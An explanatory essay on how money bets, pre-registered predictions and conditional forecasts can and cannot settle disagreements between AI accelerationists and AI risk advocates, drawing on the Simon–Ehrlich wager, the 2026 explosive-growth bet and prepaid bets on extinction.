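# Bets and Recorded Predictions Between AI Accelerationists and AI Risk Advocates: What They Can Settle

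## The dispute, and the kinds of agreement used to test it

People who disagree about artificial intelligence sometimes put the disagreement on record. They bet money on what AI systems will do by a given date, publish forecasts that anyone can check later, or agree that a named event would change the policy they support. Scientists and economists have done the same over climate and natural resources, hoping to set a date when someone in a long-running argument would have to concede something. The parties to the AI dispute disagree about both how fast the technology will advance and how dangerous it will be, and an agreement that tests one question may not test the other.

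In this dispute, accelerationists want AI developed quickly and think the benefits outweigh the risks. AI risk advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and want strong precautions or a slowdown. Progress sceptics expect AI to advance or spread slowly, whatever they think of its dangers. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

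### Speed and danger

| | Thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility | Thinks the benefits outweigh the risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects fast progress** | AI risk advocates who expect AGI soon and want precautions in place before it arrives | Accelerationists who expect AGI soon and would like it sooner |
| **Expects slow progress** | Progress sceptics who still fear what advanced AI would do, whenever it comes | Progress sceptics who find talk of catastrophe premature or wrong, including accelerationists who worry that progress will stall |

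Accelerationists and AI risk advocates disagree largely about whether very capable AI would be good or bad for people. An accelerationist who promises cured diseases and great wealth expects AI to become very capable, and so does the AI risk advocate who fears it. The two may well want the same side of a bet on whether AI will reach some level of ability by 2030.

Many well-known bets are about how fast AI will progress. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, a sceptic about progress, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. A win for Kurzweil would please an accelerationist and alarm an AI risk advocate, but it would not prove either wrong. Bets on AI's danger are rarer, though the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI risk advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky have one on whether AI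 will have ended the world by 2030.

Public debate tends to mix the rows together. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a set of language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. Optimists on existential risk commonly argued that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists, or that AI, being designed rather than evolved, lacks the drives that would make it hostile. Only the first argument is about speed, so a guest who lost a bet on AI progress might have to rethink that argument but not the second.

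In the same study, Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and looked for the disagreements that did not depend on any other. On existential risk, 40.1% of these were about causes (what would lead to what), 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. A bet on the pace of progress would bear on the first question but hardly on the second. In the debate about employment, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that jobs will be lost, so a bet on job losses alone would not separate them.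 They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether the losses will correct themselves without government action.

These percentages are rough because they come from language models sorting summaries of podcast conversations. They also cover only what people argue, and some of the divide may lie elsewhere. A speaker in Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue* compared effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, with the "progress community", which champions technological growth. The speaker suspected that one side is by temperament worried about what could go wrong and the other excited about what could go right, and that this difference would be hard to resolve by rational argument. The speaker also said that the worried side thinks progress is almost unstoppable, while the excited side thinks it is fragile. So the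 agreement on speed is common but not universal, and a bet on speed is more useful where people disagree about it.

### Four forms of agreement

The agreements that people have tried or proposed come in four forms, here with one example each. The last three examples are invented.

- A money bet commits the loser to pay the winner: Kapor and Kurzweil's wager on the Turing test.
- A pre-registered prediction is a forecast that someone publishes before the outcome is known, with a date and a rule for judging it: "By 31 December 2028 an AI system will top this benchmark, according to its maintainers' public table."
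- A conditional forecast is a probability that someone gives on the assumption that another event does or does not happen: "If no treaty limits AI training by 2030, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 15%."
- A shared trigger is an event that opposing parties agree in advance will change what they do or support: "If an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory's computers before 2029, we will both back compulsory licensing."

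A forecast needs a rule for judging it, though the rule is easy to leave out. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the AI progress he expected. Scott Alexander, his co-author on a later scenario, said on the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that the forecast had come out almost exactly right. Kokotajlo thought that was too generous, because he had got a bunch of things right and a bunch wrong, though the story held up well overall. Both were friendly readers, and hostile readers would have even more room to disagree.

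### Credence, odds and the Bayes factor

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. The odds of a bet also imply a probability, which is the chance of winning at which the bettor would break even on average. For someone who stakes $10 to win $30 if an event happens, the implied probability is 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, or 25%. Anyone whose credence is higher than that should expect to gain by taking the bet, and anyone whose credence is lower should prefer the other side.

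Suppose people are betting on whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will complete a month's worth of a skilled programmer's work without help. In this made-up example, a progress sceptic gives it a 20% chance, while an accelerationist and an AI risk advocate both give it 80%. If the sceptic bets against the accelerationist at even odds, with $100 a side, each expects to gain 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = $60, so both would take the bet. The accelerationist and the AI risk advocate have no reason to bet against each other, because they give the event the same probability and would want the same side at any given odds.

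Suppose the event happens. The Bayes factor measures how strongly this should count, by dividing the probability of the outcome under one view by its probability under another. For fast progress against slow, it is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so an onlooker who thought the two views equally likely should move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 4 to 1, a credence of 80% in fast progress. For the accelerationist's view against the AI risk advocate's, it is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so an onlooker who was undecided about danger should remain equally undecided.

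A money bet can pay out in full even when the result is only very weak evidence for the winner's view, with a Bayes factor barely above 1. The most famous bet between an optimist and a pessimist may be an example.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, argued in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that a growing population would outrun the planet's resources. The economist Julian Simon thought scarcity would raise prices, higher prices would lead people to look for new supplies and substitutes, and prices would then fall again. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Simon first offered to stake $10,000 that raw materials outside government control would not become more expensive "in the long run". The bet he and Ehrlich actually made, in 1980, ran for ten years.

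Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials. With two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper they bought $200 worth of each at September 1980 prices. If the basket was worth more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If it was worth less, Ehrlich would pay the difference. Simon took the greater risk, since prices can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero.

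All five metals became cheaper in real terms, tin and tungsten by more than 60%, nickel and chromium only slightly. Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) reports that the basket's real price fell by 36%. The cheque makes the drop look larger because it was in 1990 dollars, when it took nearly $1,600 to match $1,000 of 1980 money. Retellings often miss this. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), an obituary from Simon's side of the argument, says the price fell by more than 50 percent.

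Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, priced the basket from Simon and Ehrlich's bet over all 99 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, and 59.5% of the bets if each had run for 25 years. The decade they chose was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich, and the best for him was 1998 to 2008.

Simon's defenders get a different answer from much the same history. Pooley and Tupy extended the data to 2019, left out the war years, and found that Simon would have won 69.9% of the time. Leaving out wars needs a defence, since a bettor in 1910 could not have done so. Our World in Data scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and found a roughly even split. Ehrlich would have won on nickel and chromium if the bet had ended a year earlier. The choice of metals also mattered. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the wager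 as Simon's short sale of a portfolio Ehrlich had assembled, and concludes that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he chose the metals carefully. Simon does better over a longer period. Kirchner calculates in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that by 2024 only copper and chromium were above their 1980 prices.

A rough calculation suggests that Simon's win was only weak evidence for his theory of scarcity. Suppose he would win such a bet seven times in ten if the theory were right and four times in ten if it were wrong, since wars, cartels and recessions also move metal prices. The Bayes factor is then 1.75, so someone who began at 50% on Simon's theory should have ended at about 64%. That is some evidence, but far too little to settle a dispute about the future of humanity. Hannah Ritchie, who did the analysis for Our World in Data, ends up closer to Simon's view, mostly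 because of longer-term data and not the bet. Over more than a century, the prices of these metals barely changed while world output grew many times over (annual copper production is 40 times what it was in 1900).

### What each camp took from it

Simon's supporters drew broad conclusions from the result. In *The Two Bets*, Karpf quotes the historian Paul Sabin's judgment that, to conservatives and libertarians, it proved that environmentalists were fools. Environmental economics textbooks still tell the story, and Kiel and colleagues complain that some people treat it as proof that scarcity does not matter at all.

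"The bet doesn't mean anything," Ehrlich said, in a reply that Meadows (1991) recorded soon afterwards. He compared Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and reports, on passing the tenth floor, that all is well so far. Ehrlich still expected metal prices to rise eventually, but he worried most about the planet's shrinking capacity to absorb human damage, which metal prices don't measure. He had just lost, so he had a motive to dismiss the bet, but his position is coherent. An AI risk advocate can make the same argument, that if the danger comes at the end, the absence of harm so far is not reassuring.

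Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a rematch. Simon offered to raise the stake to $20,000. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider instead proposed 15 trends that they expected to worsen over ten years, including global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air and cropland per person. Simon refused because he cared about human welfare and considered these trends indirect measures of it at best. He compared the offer to a bet on the weather or the state of the track when he had predicted better athletic performances. If he had accepted, he would have lost on 11 of the 15, and very likely would have said that it didn't matter. Each man was ready to bet on the indicators that his own theory made important. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, note that scholars still argue over what the original result meant.

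Losing did not change the optimists' minds either. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen bet Hugh Ellsaesser, a sceptic of greenhouse warming, $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record by three separate measures. Hansen won within six months. Ellsaesser told people that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion was unchanged. Meadows concluded that neither bet had changed any minds. That is accurate about the four bettors but may be wrong about onlookers, whom nobody surveyed. *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, the Breakthrough Institute's review of Sabin's book on the wager, quotes him as finding that Simon and Ehrlich's refusal to concede anything made the weaknesses in both their arguments worse.

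People have also bet on catastrophe directly, instead of on a proxy such as metal prices. In 1995 Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, bet the anti-technology writer Kirkpatrick Sale $1,000 that by 2020 the world would not be even close to a combination of currency collapse, war between rich and poor, and environmental disaster. An editor who had worked with both men ruled for Kelly but gave Sale the point on the environment. According to Karpf, Sale took a year to concede and Kelly came away more optimistic. Karpf would have asked instead whether the world had moved towards Sale's fears or Kelly's hopes, and on that question he thinks Sale was closer to right.

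### The question put to the two AI camps

In November 2023 Nathan Young asked on social media which of their disagreements "AI safety/accelerationist people" could bet on, and what concrete events in the next two years would prove one side right or wrong. Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress and is impatient with calls to slow or pause AI, shared the question in *Jason's links digest, 2023-11-24* (2023). The digest also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI risk advocates write.

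A reader there answered that the question was confused. The reader wrote that much of what AI risk advocates fear concerns a world in which AI holds most of the power. AI would not have that much power within two years, so events in that time could not show what such a world would be like. The reader added that some warnings had already come true. AI risk advocates had predicted that people would find it hard to keep an AI "boxed", or shut off from the outside world, and by 2023 ChatGPT was browsing the internet. The reader did not expect this, any similar success, or predictions about autonomous weapons to persuade a single accelerationist.

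This is the same argument as Ehrlich's falling man, and it is equally strong, but it sets a higher standard than a bet needs to meet. An early event only has to be more probable on one view than on the other, even if it doesn't prove either right. The boxing example fails that test because an accelerationist could have predicted a browsing chatbot just as confidently, and looked forward to it. An event that divided the camps would have to come from the causal disagreements that Koçak and colleagues counted, such as whether people can contain and repair the failures of AI systems weaker than the ones they fear. By the time Young's two years ran out in November 2025, people had made plenty of bets about AI, but most were about how fast it would progress.

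## What odds and stakes reveal about belief

Taking a bet on AI reveals something about the bettor's beliefs, and the odds limit how much. Suppose a person risks *a* dollars to win *b* dollars on an event and thinks the event has probability *p*. Their expected winnings are *pb* and their expected losses are (1 − *p*)*a*, so the bet is worth taking when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*). The fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) is called the implied probability, and the bet is worth taking for the opponent if they think the event's probability is lower than that.

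Two people can both expect to gain from a bet only if its odds imply a probability between their own estimates. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about whether AI will make the economy grow explosively, one debater put the chance at 65% and the other at 10% to 20%. If the sceptic's estimate is 15%, both would expect to gain from a bet in which the sceptic stakes between about 54 cents and $5.67 for every dollar the optimist stakes. At $1.50, which implies a probability of 40%, each would expect to make 62.5 cents.

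When two people bet at odds that imply a 20% probability, an observer learns that one thinks the probability is higher and the other thinks it is lower. Their estimates could be 90% and 1%, or 21% and 19%. The size of the stakes is a clue to how far apart they are, since someone at 21% who risks $10,000 to win $40,000 expects to gain only $500, which is hardly worth years of waiting. But people also bet for fun or to make a point.

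A forecaster can show exactly how likely he thinks an event is by offering to bet on either side at the same odds. In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok recommended this to the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had offered a critic a bet on Barack Obama's re-election. Silver's model put the odds on Obama at between 3 and 4 to 1, so Silver should have been happy to back either candidate at those odds, with a coin toss deciding which. But a forecaster who bets at his own odds expects no profit, so he needs a motive other than money.

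### The bet on explosive growth

In August 2026, five people staked a total of $300,000 on whether the American economy would soon grow explosively. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the bet on X on 14 August, and he and William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, agreed on the wording within two days. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side, and Andrew Ho joined Moll's. The deal consists of three separate bets, each between two people who pay each other directly.

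| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | Total | $240,000 |

The odds are 4:1, and the implied probability is 60,000/300,000, or 20%.

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier. At the normal twentieth-century rate of about 2% a year, growth of that size takes about seven years. A boom would count even if AI didn't cause it.

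Moll posted the clause about the peak, which protects his side from a rebound after a slump. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then recovered to 98 within a year, it would grow by more than 15% that year but remain below its old peak. MacAskill posted a clause that protects his side by counting only human beings as population. If statisticians counted AI systems too, millions of new "people" could lower output per person even as total output soared.

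The figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. MacAskill's side wins as soon as one of the bureau's releases shows a qualifying quarter, which could happen in 2030. Moll's side has to wait for the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, due in early 2034. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions do not reopen the bet. The bettors have yet to choose a neutral arbiter, who would rule on any dispute.

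All the sums are in August 2026 dollars and rise with consumer prices. No third party holds the stakes in escrow, so the winners will depend on the losers' honour and concern for their reputations. Four of the five would take their winnings in cash. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other risks to humanity's survival.

MacAskill is betting on a boom and wants his winnings to help prevent a catastrophe, but an accelerationist who doesn't fear one could take the same side.

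The threshold is lower than the one many economists have in mind. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) defines "explosive" growth as growth in world output above 30% a year. But the threshold is still very high. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030*, the AI company Anthropic modelled three possible futures for the American economy, and growth reaches 15% a year only in the one it calls extreme, where AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and do nearly all knowledge work.

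In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok judged that neither side was bluffing and said he would side with Moll. The simplest reading of the bet is that MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen put the chance of explosive growth above 20%, while Moll and Ho put it below. That reading assumes a dollar is worth the same to the bettors whichever side wins.

### What a dollar is worth when it arrives

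A year of 15% growth would make many people richer, and an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Let *v* be the worth of a dollar in the fast-growth world compared with a dollar in the ordinary one. MacAskill's side breaks even when *pbv* = (1 − *p*)*a*, which gives a credence of *a*/(*a* + *vb*). At 4:1 the results are:

| Worth of a dollar in the fast-growth world | Break-even credence |
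|---|---|
| Double | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half | 33% |
| A quarter | 50% |
| A tenth | 71% |

The break-even point moves for both sides. If a dollar is worth half as much to everyone in the fast-growth world, MacAskill's side needs to give explosive growth more than a 33% chance to accept the bet. But Moll's side can now accept at any chance below 33%, because if it loses, it pays in dollars that are worth less. An economist who gave explosive growth a 30% chance could therefore take the sceptic's side.

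By a common rule of thumb in economics, a dollar is worth half as much to a person whose wealth doubles, but one year of 15% growth doesn't double the average person's wealth. If people were a quarter richer when the bet settled than they would otherwise have been, a dollar would be worth 80% as much to them, and the break-even credence would be only 24%. Bettors with a lot of shares in AI companies could easily see their wealth double, though, and their break-even credence would be closer to 33%.

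New products complicate this because they give rich people more to spend money on. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks that in the past new products have slowed the fall in money's value to people as they get richer, but not reversed it. Trammell goes further in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, arguing that GDP is a poor guide to how well off people would be under different paths of technology, and that the future with slower GDP growth may often be the better one to live in. If that is right, the size of the boom would not determine how much a dollar was worth to anyone.

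MacAskill's case is harder still because his prize goes to charity. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson suggest that donors' investments could grow 10 to 100 times, and argue for spending most philanthropic money during the "intelligence explosion", when AI would be improving very rapidly, rather than before it. He may therefore think that $40,000 would do an unusual amount of good for a charity in the fast-growth world. But tenfold returns would make waiting worthwhile even if each dollar did only a fifth as much good as it does now, so his advice to donors doesn't reveal his *v*. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that philanthropic funding will grow faster than the returns from investing in AI, which would leave charities less in need of his prize.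 An onlooker can't tell whether his break-even credence is above or below 20%.

Bettors can correct for some of this in the terms. Bryan Caplan and the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett did so in 2023, in a bet on whether gross world product would exceed 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043. Barnett stood to win $2,000 or lose $500, again 4:1, but they measured both sums in units of an index fund of large American companies. Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on his blog Bet On It, that they did this because $2,000 would be a trivial amount in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right. Suppose the fund grew fivefold in a boom and twofold otherwise. Caplan would then owe $10,000 in a boom, when dollars would be worth least, or collect $1,000 otherwise, so the odds in dollars would become 10:1. Barnett has a similar bet with Ted Sanders, for $4,000 against $1,000. Moll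 and MacAskill's bet is linked to consumer prices, which protects the winner from inflation but not from a boom that makes the payout trivial.

The economist Robin Hanson (1990) wrote in *Could Gambling Save Science* that few people would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it. As *v* approaches zero, the break-even credence approaches 100%. For someone who expects to be dead, the prize is worth nothing, which is why people who want to bet on extinction have turned to prepaid bets.

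### Locked-up money and other holdings

Escrow would have made the bet a bad one for Moll. If he had locked up his $40,000 for seven and a half years in an account that only kept pace with inflation, and then won, he would have received $50,000, made up of his stake and MacAskill's $10,000. If he had instead invested the $40,000 at 5% a year above inflation, it would have grown to nearly $58,000, so he would have been almost $8,000 worse off even after winning the bet. Hanson's answer was to have a bank hold the stakes and pay interest on them, or to stake shares instead of cash.

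Without escrow, the delay matters less but still slightly favours MacAskill. If his side wins in mid-2030, it collects after about four years, while Moll's side cannot collect until 2034. At the same 5% discount rate, $40,000 paid in four years is worth about $32,900 today, and $10,000 paid in seven and a half years is worth about $6,900. The break-even credence therefore falls from 20% to about 17%.

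People's other investments can hide their beliefs more completely. *Betting odds* (Rice 2015) works through two bets that the economics writer Noah Smith took on American inflation. The economist Brad DeLong gave Smith 50-to-1 odds that inflation would go above 5%. Smith then gave Chovanec 25-to-1 odds that it would stay below. With $1 staked on each bet, Smith would win $50 from DeLong and pay Chovanec $25 if inflation passed 5%. Otherwise he would lose $1 to DeLong and win $1 from Chovanec. He couldn't lose money overall, whatever he believed about inflation, but someone who had seen only the second bet would have concluded that he was at least 96% sure it would stay below 5%.

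The same thing can happen in bets about AI without anyone planning it. In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered a bet, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, that AI would not transform the economy within three years. A reader of the economist Arnold Kling's newsletter pointed out that Alexander, if he owned shares, would gain far more than the $5,000 stake from the boom he was predicting, while deBoer's own shares would make his loss negligible. A programmer who fears losing her job might bet on fast progress at poor odds, as a kind of insurance. Her career is an asset that nobody can trade, and Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, credits Tyler Cowen, an economist and a critic of betting, with the point that much of anyone's portfolio consists of such assets.

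Cowen and Smith concluded that a person's whole portfolio is a better guide to belief than a bet. Caplan answered in Bet On It's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option* that someone can be right about unemployment and have no reason to buy shares, because share prices may already reflect the same forecast. A bet, by contrast, isolates one question. This argument seems right, and it also applies to AI, since a person who expects explosive growth may think AI companies are already expensive. But wording a bet to cover one question doesn't separate that question from the rest of the bettor's finances.

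The loser also might not pay. If MacAskill thought there was a 10% chance of that, his expected prize for winning would fall from $40,000 to $36,000 and his break-even credence would rise to about 22%. The economist Scott Sumner, explaining at Econlib in December 2024 why he doesn't bet, noted that a person who always pays is at a disadvantage against strangers who might not. He joked that Elon Musk would be a safe opponent because he is so famous that people would press him to pay. Six weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported the writer Sam Harris's account of a bet with Musk about the number of Covid cases. Harris said that after official figures put deaths alone at 35,000, he texted Musk to ask whether 35,000 deaths plus 600,000 cases came to more than 35,000 cases, and Musk never answered. This is only Harris's side of the story, but it shows how an informal bet can fail even when nobody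 disputes the facts.

### Whether betting improves the argument

Tabarrok called a bet a tax on bullshit because it costs more, on average, to people who don't believe what they are saying. Caplan adds that drawing up a bet forces people to say exactly what they mean, and that the prospect of losing makes them more careful. Hanson wanted scientists to bet on their claims. His example was Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift geologists dismissed as impossible for decades. If Wegener had offered a small bet at 1-to-4 odds, he would have been giving his theory at least a 20% chance of vindication. His critics would have had to bet against him or admit that "impossible" was too strong.

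Moll and MacAskill's bet shows how betting can make a vague disagreement precise. They began by disagreeing loosely about explosive growth and within two days had a number, a data series and a definition of the population, so anyone can now see what each of them would count as being wrong.

Bets are less effective at deterring insincere claims by people who profit from what they say. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, accuses Musk of making forecasts that push up the share prices of his companies. For someone who owns $100 billion in shares, a 0.01% rise is worth $10 million. If a bold forecast raises the price even that much, losing a million-dollar bet over it would be a minor business expense. On a smaller scale, deBoer said he was making his offer to "get a little juice" for scepticism about AI, which he felt everyone was ignoring. That doesn't make him insincere,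 but he could have gained from the offer even if he expected to lose the money.

Caplan concedes in Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows* that most individual bets show very little, but he says a record of many bets is better evidence. He had then won all 14 of his bets, and he had won all 23 by the time the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed his record in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*. Gelman was impressed and attributed the record to good judgment about which offers to accept. Caplan waits for someone to say something extreme and then turns it into a bet. One of Gelman's readers added that nobody knows how many bets Caplan has turned down. The record is therefore strong evidence that Caplan wins bets against people who make extreme claims, but weaker evidence of how he would do against a careful opponent.

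Cowen worries that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas in general. In Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan replies that the tax falls only on people who think aloud and then refuse to back down when others offer constructive criticism. Hanson similarly argues that people should be free to float an interesting idea and should have to bet only when they insist that others agree. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to AI, where people often say "my guess is" before making a forecast that newspapers will report as fact.

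One objection to betting is that it favours the rich. Ho alone put up $200,000 of the $240,000 staked against fast growth, so the larger total comes from two people and doesn't show how many economists agree with them. Hanson replies that rich people who bet carelessly lose their money, and that $10 a year is enough for anyone to build up a record. He accepts that the wealthy would still have more influence, as they do in most areas of life. Some of the people whose beliefs matter most in the AI dispute are so rich that no ordinary stake would make them careful, which may be a more serious problem.

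Some bettors can also change the result. Hanson admitted that a bet on someone's lifespan might tempt a murderer, but thought the danger small for basic questions about nature, which no bettor can alter. But an employee of an AI company might know in advance when it will release a model, and an executive could move the date. Tangermann describes a bet involving an executive in *Elon Musk Haters Have Found a Hilariously Easy Way to Make Money*. Users of Polymarket, a website for betting on events, were trading on whether Tesla would launch a robotaxi service before July 2025. Musk, who runs Tesla, called the bet a "money-making opportunity", and the implied probability of a launch tripled to about 40%. Those who followed his hint lost, because the rules required a service open to the general public and Tesla didn't have one in time.

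Tabarrok suggested a remedy for a milder conflict of interest, that of a journalist whose bet gives him a stake in an election. The employer puts part of the journalist's salary into a bet at the odds he has published, picks the side at random, and tells him which side only when the result is in. This gives him a reason to publish accurate odds without giving him a reason to prefer either outcome. An AI company could do the same with its executives' forecasts. The GDP bet doesn't need this arrangement because none of the five bettors could do much to change US output.

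### Marcus's offers to Musk

Caplan also holds that people who refuse to bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about. Readers can apply this claim to Musk, whom the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent progress sceptic, has publicly challenged to bet several times. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk's suggestion that AGI would arrive by 2029. According to Marcus in *Elon Musk Is Wrong About AI*, the offer started as a $100,000 bet that he drafted, and Musk had said nothing about it.

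In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, asked Musk to bet on it. Marcus had offered $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised this to $10 million. Musk didn't reply, and his staff didn't answer the Wall Street Journal's questions about it. That October, as Mind Matters reported, Marcus said his $1 million offer still stood. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level. Marcus offered another $1 million and again got no reply.

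It is tempting to conclude that Musk doesn't believe his own forecasts. But Marcus, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, admitted that in Musk's place he wouldn't have taken the 2024 bet either. As Marcus read it, Musk had claimed that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do. To win, Marcus would only have had to find one thing that the best people could do and AI could not. Musk might honestly have given 60% to some looser idea of "smarter than any one human" and 10% to the version Marcus wanted to bet on. At even odds he should then have refused. (Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, once they had a list of specific tasks.)

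People may also refuse bets for more mundane reasons. One of Marcus's readers argued that a million dollars isn't worth thirty minutes of Musk's time, and that accepting one public bet would bring him a hundred more challenges. Sumner says he turns down bets because the money wouldn't change his life and he would rather read novels than argue with strangers about whether he had won. He compares people who treat every refusal as cowardice to boys daring each other to pull a girl's ponytail.

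Suppose Musk would ignore such an offer 95% of the time if he believed his forecast and 99% of the time if he didn't. Ignoring it then gives a Bayes factor of 99/95, or about 1.04, in favor of bluffing. An onlooker who thought there was a 50% chance he was bluffing should raise that to about 51%. Repeating the offer adds very little evidence, because whatever led him to ignore the first would probably lead him to ignore the others.

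If Harris's story is true, Musk can't explain his silence by a general dislike of betting, and Tangermann notes that he has often praised prediction markets. His silence would be more informative if a challenger let him choose the odds, the wording and the judge, and gave the winnings to a charity he liked, because he would then have few innocent reasons to refuse. A counter-offer would be more informative still. If Musk offered to risk $1 million to win $4 million on his 2027 forecast, that would imply he put its probability above 20%, subject to the usual doubts about what a dollar is worth to him. For now, his record is more informative than his silence. People could check his 2024 forecast without a bet, and it had not come true when it expired at the end of 2025.

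## How to bet on the end of the world

A pessimist who stakes $100 on extinction in an ordinary bet loses the money if the world survives and collects nothing if it ends, so even someone 99% sure of doom should refuse. The blog Strange Loop Canon considers whether financial markets offer a way around this. A pessimist could buy options that gain value in a crash and sell them when other investors panic, but this works only if the panic comes while there is still time to spend the profit. The blogger initially thought pessimists had no good excuse for not betting, but eventually conceded that people who can't predict how or when extinction will happen have very little to bet on.

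In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays first. If the world ends, the pessimist has had the use of the money, and if it survives, the pessimist pays back more than he received. When Caplan announced such a bet in 2017, Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan. Financially it is almost the same, since extinction would also prevent repayment of an ordinary loan, but in the bet both sides have stated on the record why they expect to gain.

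### Three prepaid bets

Under the 2017 terms, which Caplan published in full, he paid Yudkowsky $100 and gets back $200 if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He also wins if someone who controls an AGI deliberately uses it to end the world, since Yudkowsky bet only on AI that nobody controls.

Yudkowsky explained that the bet began partly as a joke. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo, while Caplan kept winning. He decided to "exploit" Caplan's luck by getting him to bet on the world's survival. He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about 2030.

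Greg Colbourn, an investor and AI risk advocate, has taken the pessimist's side twice. He first bet against Vasco Grilo, who had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety but had come to think animal charities did more good. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) put the annual risk of human extinction at one in ten million. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 in January 2028. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Colbourn then accepted Yudkowsky's terms at a larger stake.

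| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if people survive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 |

All three repayments rise with inflation, so the optimist doubles his money in real terms.

### The pessimist's break-even point

Suppose the pessimist receives *R* now and owes *K* in *t* years if the world survives. At a real interest rate *r*, a debt of *K* due in *t* years costs *K*/(1 + *r*)^*t* in today's money. If the pessimist's probability of doom by the deadline is *p*, he expects to owe the money with probability 1 − *p*. He therefore gains when *R* > (1 − *p*)*K*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, and he breaks even at

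*p* = 1 − (*R*/*K*)(1 + *r*)^*t*.

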